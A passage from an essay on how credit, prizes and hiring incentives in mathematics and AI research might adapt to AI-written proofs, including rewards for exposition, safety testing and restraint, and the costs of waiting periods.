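For large collaborations, Harvard CMSA's report suggests naming each person's role, such as investigation, validation or writing, as laboratory scientists often do. Such a rule might have simplified the Navier–Stokes dispute. Alpöge's place on a paper would have depended on what he had done, and he would have been expected to disclose his job at Anthropic. But the rule would not have settled who owned a proof that OpenAI's agents had written. Spielman proposes that experts who write a good account of an AI proof should be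 its authors, and that the company should get an acknowledgement. A lab that wants publicity for its model may accept an acknowledgement more readily than individual researchers would.

### Rewarding people who explain

Prize juries can withhold payment until mathematicians understand a solution, much as the Clay Institute does. The reward then depends on the quality of the explanation rather than the date of the announcement. But prizes are rare, and a lab can get years of publicity before a jury decides.

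Judging understanding is also difficult. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the standard for understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and he expects groups to interpret AI proofs the same way. That is a good argument against requiring one person to understand a whole proof, but a jury could still ask a group to explain the main ideas.

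Giving credit for explanations could start a new race. Spielman points out that people will put less work into a clear account if they don't know how many others are writing one. Assigning the job to chosen experts would solve this, but AGMAI objected to something similar in October. A public list of who is working on what might be a tolerable compromise.

Hiring committees influence most careers more than prize juries do. Harvard CMSA's report recommends that they count exposition, new questions and independent proofs, even those that overlap with an AI result. Credit for good questions may become especially important. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field", and mathematicians who agree may stop sharing their best problems.

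In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges each institution to change its criteria now, without waiting for the rest. This is more realistic than asking a lab to wait alone, because a department that values exposition can hire good people other departments have overlooked. Young mathematicians will still hesitate to change how they work if most employers keep counting theorems.

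### Prestige for safety and restraint

AI researchers could also admire careful work more. Conferences could give prizes for finding a serious fault in a model before its release, and funders could pay for safety testing without making researchers compete to be first. The US government funded work on protein structures this way from 2000 to 2015, as Kellogg Insight describes, and structural genomics groups with such funding rushed less than other laboratories. There is little comparable evidence for AI beyond Amodei's account of companies taking an interest in safety practices that attracted recruits to a rival.

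Safety researchers can scoop one another too, so a prize for the first team to find a fault might produce hurried reports. A prize for the most thorough test would be safer. Restraint is harder to reward, because outsiders can't tell a lab that held back a strong model from a lab that didn't have one. Depositing dated test results would help a lab prove later what it had and when, but wouldn't show whether it waited out of caution or for commercial reasons.

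### The case against slowing down

A waiting period gives up some of the prompt disclosure that the priority rule encourages. Suppose a lab solves a problem that 20 other people are working on. If the lab says nothing for three months, they spend another five person-years on it. Alper, Barany and colleagues think some delay can be worth accepting to protect mathematicians' values. That is reasonable for a theorem with no urgent use, but much less so for a fault in a widely used AI model, because the developer needs to know about it immediately.

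If finishing second earned as much credit as finishing first, some teams might let others do the hard part. This is a good reason not to abolish the winner's advantage, but a weaker reason not to reduce it. Structural biologists compete intensely for a modest advantage, so fields where people believe the winner takes everything could probably reduce the reward.

The advantage that outsiders gain is a bigger problem for AI. An agreement among American labs wouldn't bind a Chinese lab or a student with a good chatbot, and the longer its members wait, the more results outsiders can claim first. If outsiders reach a given result once a year on average, a lab that waits three months has a 22 percent chance of losing it to them. If they reach it once a month, the chance is 95 percent. As AI makes rivals faster, labs will only keep to shorter waiting periods, perhaps just a few days, which is enough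 time to check the citations but not to understand a difficult proof.
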